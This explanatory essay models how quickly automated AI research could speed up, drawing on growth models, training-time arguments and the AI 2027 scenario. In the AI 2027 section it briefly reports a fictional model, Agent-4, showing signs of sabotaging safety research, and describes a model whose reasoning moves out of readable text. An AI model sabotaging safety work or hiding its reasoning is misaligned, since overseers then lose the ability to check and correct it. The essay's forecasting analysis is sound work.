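Much depends on how well AI labour can replace experiment compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that research input is the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. Doubling AI labour while compute stays fixed then raises research input by 41%, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If instead each idea needs a fixed amount of computation to test, additional AI researchers would have to wait for chips. Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to measure how well one input replaces the other, but their results were inconclusive.

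A related objection is that some algorithms only pay off at a larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and others that pretraining algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. In an extreme version, capabilities depend on the smaller of two quantities, algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T:

C = min(A, T) × T

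Once A passes T, further research adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Forethought takes this limit seriously in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). If algorithms improved half as fast with training compute held constant, r would halve, which Forethought says could very plausibly block an explosion. Halving Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 gives 0.6, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues, however, suggest that researchers may have found large-scale algorithms because they kept getting larger computers, and that a company stuck with fixed hardware would look for methods suited to it. Academic groups already do this to some extent, but nobody knows how much such a search would find.

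### Simulating the explosion

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations of the period after full automation, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time. They define full automation as AI that could replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The three inputs that matter most are the initial speed-up in software progress, the returns to research (r), and how far software is from the point where it can't improve further.

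The initial speed-up is far below the 900-fold increase in labour because copies duplicate each other's work and share the same experiment chips. Under the square-root rule, 30-fold faster thinking gives a 5.5-fold speed-up. Having 30 times as many copies multiplies that by only 2.8, for a total of 15. Survey answers from five AI researchers imply a speed-up of about 10, or 28 when they estimated each source of speed-up separately. Davidson and Houlden use a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32.

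They also add a fourth input, p, for the diminishing value of extra parallel labour. Doubling it multiplies the pace of research by 2^p, with a median p of 0.3, whereas the simple derivation above has p equal to 1. The number of doublings before the pace doubles becomes:

N = r / (p × (r − 1))

N is about 5 to 6 when r is 2.5, which they call close to the median among the cases where progress accelerates. N is 20 at their overall median r of 1.2. Each tenfold generation would then take 0.89 times as long as the one before, and all the generations together would take about nine times as long as the first, compared with 2.7 times for N = 5.

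Software also can't improve forever. To estimate how much room is left, Davidson and Houlden suppose that a company trains the first fully automated researcher with 10^28 FLOP, while a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^24 in 30 years of learning. Matching the brain would therefore cut training compute by a factor of about 10,000. They argue that the brain is also far from optimal, because it gets very little data for its number of connections, a person spends only part of the day on relevant study, and evolution had to build it out of slow cells. In total, they estimate that between 6 and 16 tenfold gains remain. They admit that the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork and that the largest gain on record for a single language model, GPT-2, was about a hundredfold over three years. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

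The results are probabilities that software alone would deliver several years of ordinary AI progress in a short time.

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

"Progress" here includes the gains companies normally get from extra chips. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years' worth of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement. They estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a generation that takes a hundredfold increase normally arrives every two years. Three years' worth of progress in one year would shorten that interval to eight months on average, and ten years' worth would shorten it to about ten weeks.

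It is hard to tell from a yearly average whether each interval is shorter than the last. A single run of the published formulas, with every input at its median, shows the order of events. Davidson and Houlden count a gain in capability as an equivalent number of extra copies of the AI. In these units, software normally doubles every three months, so a tenfold gain takes ten months. After automation, tenfold gains arrive as follows.

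| Tenfold gain | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days taken | 36 | 34 | 33 | 34 | 38 | 46 | 64 |

The initial speed-up cuts the interval from ten months to five weeks, and the feedback then takes off only another three or four days before approaching limits push r below 1. The year still brings a little over three years' worth of progress, in line with the published odds. In the more extreme simulations, r starts higher and the limits are further off, so the feedback shortens the intervals more. With r at 3.6 and p at 0.3, each tenfold gain at first takes 0.61 times as long as the one before.

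*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology. If the number is above 1, an improvement leads to larger and larger improvements in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, the effects die away. In the paper's simplest model, raising baseline research productivity speeds up progress without changing which side of the threshold the system is on. One very fast generation is therefore weak evidence that the next will be faster.

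Davidson and Houlden's odds don't account for pauses for safety checks or legal advice, which would lengthen the intervals, or for the company getting new chips, which would shorten them. Weaker AI may also have found the easiest improvements before full automation arrives. In a variant with a gradual build-up over five years, the chance of ten years' worth of progress in one year rises from about 17% to 32%, but they attribute this to the higher r and more distant limits they chose for it. Letting training runs shorten as progress speeds up, so that retraining keeps pace, hardly affects the results.

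### Data

Better software can come from better training data as well as better algorithms, and much of that data comes from people. Companies filter the internet for good writing, pay experts to record how they solve problems, and build practice environments in which a model must reproduce software that people wrote. Once AI is better than the experts, this supply runs out. Forethought accepts that AI would then have to create data better than any that exists, and that this is harder than collecting existing data.

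New techniques cause a similar difficulty. Today's models learned about the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, from millions of tutorials, discussions and pieces of code, but a technique that an AI invented last week would have only one write-up. Since current models need many examples to learn anything well, an AI might match human researchers at using older methods but fall behind them at using methods it invented. It could write tutorials itself, but that would take time and computation.

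Forethought replies that both problems slow every step by about the same proportion. If every step took 50% longer, the intervals of 100, 63 and 40 days in the earlier example with N = 5 would become 150, 95 and 60. The sequence would end after about 407 days instead of 271, but each interval would still be 0.63 of the last. This holds only if the slowdown stays constant. If making good data got about 1.6 times harder with every generation, the intervals would stop shrinking. Forethought argues that the human ceiling has to be passed only once, and that checking the answer to a hard problem stays easier than solving it.

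Sceptics doubt that data for research skills would be so easy to make. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports the argument of Tom Reed, formerly of the AI policy research centre GovAI, that much of what makes a good researcher exists only in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done. Recording experts at work might take months, the first attempt would probably fail, and many such delays could add several years to the process. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI developers, says that too few top experts are available and that rushing the work produces "slop".

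Reed's objection applies mostly to the period before AI can do all the research, and Forethought partly agrees with him. It thinks a shortage of data could plausibly delay the start of that stage, because models have seen a great deal of code but few examples of good judgement about which experiments to run. A delay would not change the later intervals between generations. But if models still lacked that judgement, people would have to supply it, and their speed would limit the research.

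### Whether feedback is strong enough now

Forethought's models start on the day AI can do all the research, whereas Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists and AI researchers, ask how strong the feedback already is. They begin with a model of technology in general that Charles Jones published in 1995. In it, research labour adds to the stock of ideas, and the existing stock makes new ideas easier or harder to find. The size of each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Progress keeps accelerating without extra labour only if 1% more ideas raise the rate of discovery by more than 1%. Studies of industries from farming to semiconductors find values of this elasticity well below 1.

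AI adds a loop to this picture. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration as:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithms > 1

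The return to research corresponds to r. If progress has been steady, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has improved about threefold a year. The number of researchers and the stock of chips for experiments have also grown about threefold a year, so the return is about 1.

The last term is the easiest to estimate. Across past models, each doubling of training compute has come with a rise of about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes the elasticity about 6.5 on the paper's scale. If better algorithms count the same as more compute, a step as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, about 24 points, would need a 40-fold gain in efficiency on fixed hardware. At a threefold gain per year, that would take about 40 months, longer than the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, when hardware was also growing.

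The remaining term is how much each extra index point raises research effort, and the paper has almost no direct evidence for it. The term would have to be about 0.15 (1 divided by 6.5), or 15% more research effort per point. For example, the paper treats Claude Opus 4.8 as one point better than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. Epoch AI's later scores put the two models 1.8 points apart, which raises the required gain to about 28%.

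To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. That is below 15%, so they conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though apparently getting stronger.

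The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The table changes only the paper's figure for algorithmic progress, replacing it with others the paper cites.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining at frontier scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the paper's choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
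| 10-fold (a 2026 estimate for all stages) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, 9% would be enough. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold lately, which would mean a lower return. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding models had increased 100-fold in six months. The 9% is also likely too high, because the engineers were judging their own work and people's work is only part of research. If labour accounts for about a third of research input, as an older estimate of its share of development costs suggests, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by only about 3% per point.

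The average also doesn't show how the response has changed over time. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last nine points instead of all sixteen, it would equal 15% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is increasing, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

A feedback loop below the threshold still shortens the intervals between generations. The paper's numbers give a loop strength of 0.09 × 6.5 × 1, or about 0.56, so each improvement eventually leads to further improvements 0.56 times as large, and these lead to more in turn, for a total of about 2.3 times the original gain. Feedback of this strength could raise the long-run pace of progress considerably, but once the pace settled, the intervals would stop shrinking unless the links in the loop got stronger or companies kept adding people and chips at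 an increasing rate.

### Spurts, narrow gains and money

The feedback from one AI generation to the next could also weaken. By Amdahl's law, if two processes each took half of a training run's computation and AI could improve only one of them, the run would become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and less with designing new architectures. That would produce a burst of quick generations, then a slowdown until AI also learned to improve the other process.

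*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot that helps pick the apples it can reach. METR found a similar pattern when it paid for agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, and its returns fell much less as spending rose. The agents' results come from one small optimisation task, so they don't show how well agents would do across all of a frontier company's research.

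A spurt could also be real but narrow, if AI became excellent at the tasks that improve algorithms without getting much better at medicine or management. In the paper's equations, algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate while broad capabilities did not. The intervals would shrink for someone counting generations by effective compute, but might not change for someone counting by economic usefulness. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration in narrow, easily checked skills is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, though a narrow system might discover a better way of learning that then spreads to everything else.

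A company with better models can also earn more revenue and use it to buy more chips and data, which creates another feedback loop. Including this loop makes the condition easier to meet, and it can sustain acceleration even when algorithms alone would not. But the loop is slower because companies have to build the hardware, and it depends on public consent. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

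In a July 2026 note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called its calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper asks AI companies for figures that would narrow the range, including how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents. Nobody outside the companies has data on that division.

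Full automation would strengthen the loop because AI would do all of the labour. Davidson and Houlden treat a doubling of training efficiency as worth about two doublings of AI labour, and they treat labour as half of research input. Research effort would then double each time efficiency doubled. Multiplying this by the economists' return to research of 1 gives a loop strength of 1, at which every interval is as long as the last. Post-training gains would push the loop strength above 1, while a fixed scale of hardware and a shrinking supply of easy improvements would push it below.

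## Whether retraining from scratch slows the feedback loop

Many algorithmic improvements help AI researchers only after a company has trained a new model with them, but growth models of an intelligence explosion usually treat the benefit as immediate. If AI researchers discover a better network architecture a week into a three-month training run, the model in training keeps the old one, and the discovery doesn't make the researchers more capable until a later run ends. According to this objection, training time would slow the feedback loop no matter how fast the research went.

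In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suppose that software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months after full automation, and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The ninth doubling would then take about 15 days. A company that started a three-month training run at that point would finish at least six doublings behind, with a model that had needed at least 64 times as much computation as the newest algorithms would. The calculation leaves out training time, which the paper treats as a separate obstacle, and there is no direct evidence in the paper on how much long runs could slow progress.

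### Spending software gains on shorter runs

Tom Davidson addresses the objection most directly in a 2025 note for Forethought, where he argues that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it. His short theoretical argument and his spreadsheet models both support that conclusion, but they give widely different estimates of the delay. He calls the work a "rough research note" and expresses limited confidence in its methods and conclusions.

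In the theoretical argument, each cycle consists of improving the software and then training a model with it. To double the pace of the cycle, AI researchers have to do the research twice as fast and halve the training time. They can halve the training time by training an equally capable model on half the compute, which uses up one doubling of training efficiency. Davidson's rough median is that software must double five times before the pace of research doubles (N = 5). The shorter training run requires one more doubling (N = 6), so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a very fast case with N = 1, the extra doubling makes N = 2, so acceleration takes twice as long.

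The table converts these values into intervals, counting a tenfold gain in software as a generation and starting every case at 100 days.

| Case | N | Each interval as a multiple of the last | First four intervals, in days | All intervals together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, no retraining | 5 | 0.63 | 100, 63, 40, 25 | 271 days |
| Median, with retraining | 6 | 0.68 | 100, 68, 46, 32 | 314 days |
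| Very fast, no retraining | 1 | 0.10 | 100, 10, 1, 0.1 | 111 days |
| Very fast, with retraining | 2 | 0.32 | 100, 32, 10, 3 | 146 days |

The totals differ by less than 20% and 100% because the rows have the same first interval but not the same starting pace. In the median case, retraining adds only a week to the fourth interval. In the very fast case, it lengthens the fourth interval from a few hours to three days.

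Adding a single doubling probably understates the delay. In the growth model Davidson uses, each software doubling makes the next one harder, even if the company uses the gain to shorten training runs. With N at 5, each doubling takes about 1.74 times as much research as the one before. The next table compares how much research the AI systems can do with how much the next doubling needs, both relative to the start.

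| Software doublings | Spent on better models | Spent on a shorter run | Research capacity | Research needed for the next doubling | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 32 | 16 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 32 | 28 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 512 | 256 | 2 |

After six doublings the run is half as long, but the research is only 15% faster. Both steps reach double speed after ten. The general result takes a few lines. Let S be the level of software, K the research done so far, M the effective compute of the latest model and g the pace of software progress. Research capacity is proportional to M, and a model's effective compute is its run length times the efficiency of its algorithms. If the run length falls in step with the pace:

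g ∝ M / K and M ∝ S / g, so g² ∝ S / K

Since S = K^r, this makes g proportional to S^((1 − 1/r)/2), half the exponent without retraining. N therefore doubles instead of rising by one. With N = 10, the first four intervals are 100, 79, 63 and 50 days, and all the intervals together take 486 days. This is a new calculation from Davidson's assumptions, and his own figure remains N = 6. It matches his result when N is 1, and it supports his view that retraining can't by itself turn acceleration into a slowdown, because twice a finite N is still finite. But the delay in the median case would be about 100% rather than 20%.

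### The spreadsheet models

Davidson's spreadsheets start when a company finishes training an AI system able to do all of its research. The training run took 100 days and used 10^29 FLOP. The company then uses half of the same compute to find better algorithms and half to keep training the model. The AI researchers become more productive in proportion to the model's cumulative effective training compute. In the version without retraining, all the compute goes to research and better algorithms take effect at once. Software initially doubles about once a month, roughly ten times the pace in early 2025.

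Continued training makes little difference at first, because the added computation is small compared with the 100 days already done. With N = 3, the model's effective compute rises from 1 × 10^29 FLOP to 1.6 × 10^29 after 60 days, 2.5 × 10^29 after 100 and 1.3 × 10^30 after 200. Davidson describes the last figure as a hundredfold increase, but it is 13-fold, and solving his equations gives the same result.

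Each spreadsheet runs until AI capabilities become infinite, so the months in this table measure how fast progress accelerates and do not predict a date.

| N | First software doubling, in months | Months to the end point without retraining | With retraining, after a 100-day run | With retraining, after a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 10 | – |
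| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take 3 to 3.5 times as long if the first training run lasted 100 days, and 2 to 2.5 times as long if it lasted 30. Davidson concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs have already become much shorter or companies gain a lot from improvements that need no retraining.

Solving the same equations also gives the time between generations, which Forethought doesn't report. The next table uses N = 3 and counts a generation each time the AI researchers become ten times as productive.

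| Case | 1st interval | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without retraining | 64 days | 30 | 14 | 6 |
| With retraining, after a 30-day run | 100 days | 61 | 39 | 24 |
| With retraining, after a 100-day run | 186 days | 99 | 62 | 39 |

These sequences end after about 4, 9 and 15 months, slightly sooner than in the spreadsheets. Retraining lengthens the first interval and makes the later ones shrink more slowly. Each interval is 0.46 times as long as the previous one without retraining, while with retraining the ratio settles at about 0.63. By the fourth generation, a company that has to retrain waits four to six times as long as one that doesn't.

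### Sudden or gradual automation

Davidson attributes the gap between a 20% delay and a threefold one to the length of the first training run. In his theoretical argument, companies shorten their runs as software progress speeds up, so runs are already short by the time progress is ten times faster. In the spreadsheets, AI takes over the research while runs still last about three months. He therefore recommends the spreadsheets for a sudden, unexpected jump to full automation and the theoretical result for a gradual transition.

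Starting with a 30-day run brings the spreadsheets closer to the theory, but the explosion still takes about twice as long with retraining as without it. Undercounting what it takes to shorten runs can explain much of the remaining gap, since doubling N also doubles the time acceleration takes. Twice as long is therefore a better estimate than 20% longer for gradual automation, and three times as long is reasonable for a sudden jump.

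Companies may not shorten their runs early enough for the gradual case, because the best run length falls to about a month only when software progress reaches ten times its 2025 pace. A company that shortened its runs as progress sped up would start the explosion with something like Davidson's 30-day run, if progress accelerated slowly enough for it to plan new runs along the way. Chan and colleagues report that AI led 1% of Anthropic's research and development in March 2026 and 26% five months later. At that rate, a company could go from partial to nearly full automation in the time it takes to plan and finish a few long runs.

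### Overlapping research and training

In the theoretical argument, research and training happen one after the other. In practice they overlap, which shortens the interval between releases more than it speeds up the feedback loop. The spreadsheets already include this overlap, with research and training each using half the compute throughout, but retraining still delays the end point several-fold.

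Another assumption is that halving the computation always halves the training time. That holds if the model learns as much from half as many training steps, but not if the number of steps stays the same and communication between chips limits how fast each step can run. Davidson accepts that retraining could slow an explosion much more if companies can't spread training over their chips well enough.

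Even if training could always be spread out further, software gains would eventually run out. With N at 5 before retraining and 10 after it, each halving of the run takes a thousandfold gain in software. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 6 to 16 remaining tenfold gains would allow two to five halvings. That would shorten a 100-day run to between about 3 and 25 days. This calculation is generous because it holds N constant even as software nears its limit.

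### Continual training and starting over

In the spreadsheets, the company keeps training the same model with the newest algorithms and never starts from scratch. The original 10^29 FLOP always count at their original efficiency. Starting over would discard that computation, but all the new computation would use the best algorithms.

In the equations for N = 3, retraining from scratch takes less time as software improves, but the new model still ends up behind one that never stopped training. A fresh run started on day 0, on the same half of the compute, would need 200 days to match the existing model as it stood that day. A run started on day 100 would need about 75 days to do the same, and one started on day 200 about 50. In the 50 days after day 200, the model that never stopped training would become three times as strong as it was on day 200.

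A company has reason to train from scratch when it can't add an improvement, such as a new architecture, to an existing model, or when patching a system would take more training than a fresh run, as it did with OpenAI Five. Davidson assumes in his spreadsheets that a company can add every improvement midway. If some improvements had to wait for a fresh run, the intervals between generations would be longer than his figures imply. Ege Erdil, a researcher on AI and economic growth, built a version of the spreadsheet in which the company must train every model from scratch, but Davidson's note gives no results from it.

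### Improvements that need no retraining

A company can also improve its AI researchers between training runs. Davidson intends the version without retraining to cover changes such as better prompts, better use of tools, quantisation (storing a model's numbers less precisely so that each answer takes less computation) and perhaps fine-tuning (a short further round of training on the same base). Real progress would mix these gains with ones that need a new run, so for N = 3 the end point should fall between his 5 months and his 16. Where it falls depends on how much of software progress takes effect immediately, which Davidson doesn't model.

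Cheaper inference, the computation a model uses to answer, is the strongest reason to expect the lower end, because it lets the same chips run more AI researchers immediately. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of running a model of fixed ability has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because of better software. They add that inference efficiency determines the size of an automated workforce more directly than training efficiency does. But existing estimates of r measure training efficiency, so the r behind Davidson's N may not describe gains that don't require retraining.

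However, more copies of the same model may not be enough. Chan and colleagues warn that a very large number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. If further progress needed better ideas rather than more labour, the company would have to train a more capable model, and the delay from training would return. They say repeatedly post-training one base model might avoid long training runs, but it is unclear how far this can go.

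In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) compares feedback loops that take seconds, such as an agent rewriting its own scaffolding, with ones that take months, such as designing a better pretraining method. He argues that the fast loops cover only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research, so their gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same. He thinks an agent that kept redesigning its scaffolding might improve for a while but would be very unlikely to take off.

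### Larger steps at a fixed interval

Ord's main argument is about generation time, which he defines as the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle. Growth models usually treat progress as continuous, so each small gain starts speeding up research immediately. Davidson's spreadsheets do the same even when they include retraining, which is why they can reach infinite capability in a few months. In Ord's model, capability rises in separate steps that each take time. If each step takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many steps fit before any given date, so capability can't become infinite by then, however much each step adds.

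Even if each generation takes less time than the last, with the intervals approaching zero, they may not shrink fast enough for progress to become infinite in a finite time. For example, if the nth generation takes 100/n days (100, 50, 33, 25 and so on), the total time grows without limit. In Ord's view, no amount of improvement per generation can make up for intervals that shrink too slowly.

He thinks it highly unlikely that companies could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. He discusses Eth and Davidson's idea that AI systems could keep making their successors faster to train, but expects training time to reach a minimum. As AI takes over the research, the generation time would fall and progress would accelerate. Once the generation time reached its minimum, progress could continue at a fast but steady exponential rate if each generation improved on the last by the same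 proportion. Progress would later level off. For example, if the minimum were 20 days and each generation were ten times as capable as the last, capability would rise tenfold every 20 days.

Progress could also keep accelerating after the intervals between generations stopped shrinking, if each generation brought a bigger gain than the last. Suppose every generation takes 100 days and successive generations improve software 2-fold, 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold. The average time per doubling falls from 100 days to 50, 25 and 12.5, but a new generation still appears every 100 days. The number of generations per year would therefore not reflect the acceleration.

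This makes doubling times a poor guide to the intervals between models. If software soon doubles every two weeks, a new model could appear every two weeks or a far stronger one every three months, depending largely on how long retraining takes. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks that computers can check. Chan and colleagues propose that companies also report how much training runs and experiments are slowing their progress.

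## Scenario forecasts and the intervals they assume

Growth models produce a rate of progress but don't define how much progress makes a generation. Scenarios give each model a name and a date, so readers can count the months between them. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its main models, Agent-1 to Agent-5. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4 despite signs that it is sabotaging safety research. Agent-5 appears in the ending where OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4.

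### From Agent-1 to Agent-5

AI 2027 expresses AI's help with research as a multiplier on algorithmic progress. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. This already accounts for the time experiments take. The multiplier leaves out chips, which supply about half of AI progress in the scenario and keep growing at their usual rate, so a tenfold multiplier speeds up total progress about fivefold.

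| Model | In use at OpenBrain | What is new | Research multiplier | Months to the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | About 200 times GPT-4's training compute, and a focus on AI research | 1.5 in early 2026, 2 by January 2027 | About 14 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Almost continuous reinforcement learning, with new weights every day | 3 | 2 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Two algorithmic advances | 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August | 6 |
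| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Much better post-training of a copy of Agent-3 | 50 | 2 |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | A redesign that turns much of the network into readable code | 250 in November, 2,000 in December | – |

The timeline in the AI 2027 summary gives the multipliers for Agent-5 and links them to the capability milestones OpenBrain reaches in the same months. One of Agent-3's advances lets the model pass long lists of numbers to itself between reasoning steps instead of writing its thoughts as text. The other is a training loop in which OpenBrain lets a model use a lot of computation on a problem, trains a new version to reach the same answer quickly, and repeats the process.

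The gaps of 14, 2, 6 and 2 months don't shrink steadily, even though the multiplier rises more than 100-fold. The amount of progress in each gap varies much more than the gap's length. The next table estimates this progress by multiplying the length of each gap by the research speed, assuming the speed rises smoothly between the figures above. The scenario does not include this calculation.

| Gap | Months | Algorithmic progress, in years at the human pace |
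|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 to Agent-2 | 14 | 2 |
| Agent-2 to Agent-3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Agent-3 to Agent-4 | 6 | 7 |
| Agent-4 to Agent-5 | 2 | 21 |

The two months before Agent-5 contain about 35 times as much progress as the two months before Agent-3. This is close to Ord's case in which the steps grow while the interval stays about the same. Counting one generation for every two years of human-pace progress, the size of the step from Agent-1 to Agent-2, would give about 14 generations between January and November 2027. At November's multiplier, a generation would take three days.

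Kokotajlo and colleagues don't expect such a pace to last. In their example, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 normally halves every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the research hit diminishing returns and hard limits.

### Training time in the story

AI 2027 describes "finishes training" as already "a bit of a misnomer" by late 2025, when OpenBrain has trained Agent-1. By then, companies frequently update their models with new data or partly retrain them to fix weaknesses, so a model has no clear final version.

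AI 2027 estimates in a footnote that OpenBrain's new data centres could train a model with 10^28 FLOP in 150 days. At that speed, Agent-1's 4 × 10^27 FLOP would take 60 days. After Agent-1, OpenBrain mostly avoids long runs. In June 2027, with a chip shortage slowing progress, it decides against any new giant run and keeps improving Agent-3 with reinforcement learning. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3, so it would not be a new generation under a rule that counts only new base models. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 largely by working out how its own network functions and rewriting it, and AI 2027 gives no training time for Agent-5.

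Agent-3 is the hardest model to fit into the schedule. Its new form of memory changes the network's architecture, which is difficult to do to a model that is already trained. A new 60-day training run would just fit between January and March, but OpenBrain would have had to settle the design before Agent-2 could help with it, and in AI 2027 thousands of copies of Agent-2 help make the breakthroughs. More chips would ease the problem, since OpenBrain has about four times as many in 2027 as in late 2025, which could cut a run of Agent-1's size to a few weeks. AI 2027 doesn't explain how Agent-3's training fits into the two months.

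The length of training runs therefore doesn't determine any of the gaps between models in the story. The chip shortage affects those gaps indirectly, by slowing research. In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each of which is better at AI research than any human and thinks at about 50 times human speed. Together they speed up algorithmic progress only 50-fold, because they have to share the chips available for experiments.

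### What the public would see

Customers in the story get fewer models than OpenBrain's researchers, and they get them later.

| Public model | Release | Months since the last one | Strongest model inside OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | – | Agent-1 |
| Agent-1-mini | Late 2026 | About 9 | An improved Agent-1 |
| Agent-3-mini | July 2027 | About 8 | Agent-3 |
| Agent-5 | Mid-2028 | About 11 | Agent-5 |

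An outsider counting these releases would see no sign of an intelligence explosion, even though OpenBrain's staff would get four new models in 2027. According to AI 2027, the scenario leaves out small releases for brevity, and public models would probably come out more often than every eight months. Even so, the public never gets Agent-2 or Agent-4, and it gets only a cheaper, weaker version of Agent-3, four months after OpenBrain's staff get the full model. Agent-5 reaches the public after about seven months, though senior officials can use it after one month.

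In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 private partly because it seems dangerous. The model is also still improving quickly with further post-training, so the company sees no particular reason to turn it into a product. In July 2027, other American companies release models close to what OpenBrain had in January, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini. OpenBrain's research determines when it has a new model, but the company can delay the release while it is far ahead of its rivals.

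### Where the multipliers come from

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the reasoning for the story's speed in 2027. It forecasts four milestones instead of individual models. A superhuman coder does the coding part of AI research as well as the company's best coder but 30 times as fast, and the company can use 5% of its chips to run 30 copies for every human researcher. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one, on a logarithmic scale. Artificial superintelligence has a similar advantage over the best human at every cognitive task.

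For each gap between milestones, they estimate how long people alone would need to cross it on a fixed stock of chips. They then divide by the multiplier, which grows exponentially as the gap closes. If H is the human-only time and the multiplier rises from M₁ to M₂, the calendar time is:

H × (1/M₁ − 1/M₂) / ln(M₂/M₁)

For the gap from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, H is 4 years and the multiplier rises from 5 to 25:

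4 × (0.20 − 0.04) / 1.61 = 0.40 years, or 4.8 months

Kokotajlo and Lifland get about four months because they also allow a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. Dividing by 5 throughout would have given almost ten months. The same formula nearly reproduces the rest of the schedule.

| Gap | Human-only years (80% range) | Multiplier | Months, from the formula | Months in the story |
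|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 | 1 |

Each gap needs about five times as much human work as the last, so the gaps get shorter only because the multiplier grows by more than that each time. If the multiplier stopped at 25, the second gap would take nine months and the third almost four years.

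The multipliers are mostly estimates built from other estimates. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding becomes about 100 times as fast and then guess how much this helps the rest of the work. For example, the company could concentrate its chips on its best project (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times) and waste less chip time on experiments with bugs (1.2 to 2 times). Together, the factors give 5.8, which they round down to 5.

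They tried three methods of estimating the speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher. Multiplying separate speed-ups gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. The second method started with researchers who work 30 times as fast but have a thirtieth of the chips for each hour of their own time. Informal polls suggested that this shortage would cut their pace to about 22%, leaving a sevenfold speed-up. Adding 30 times as many researchers, raising all of them to the level of the best, and subtracting something for their lack of diversity raised the estimate to 26. The third method, based on a survey of five people who had worked at frontier companies, gave 24. The second and third methods gave similar results, but both rest on a handful of answers to hypothetical questions.

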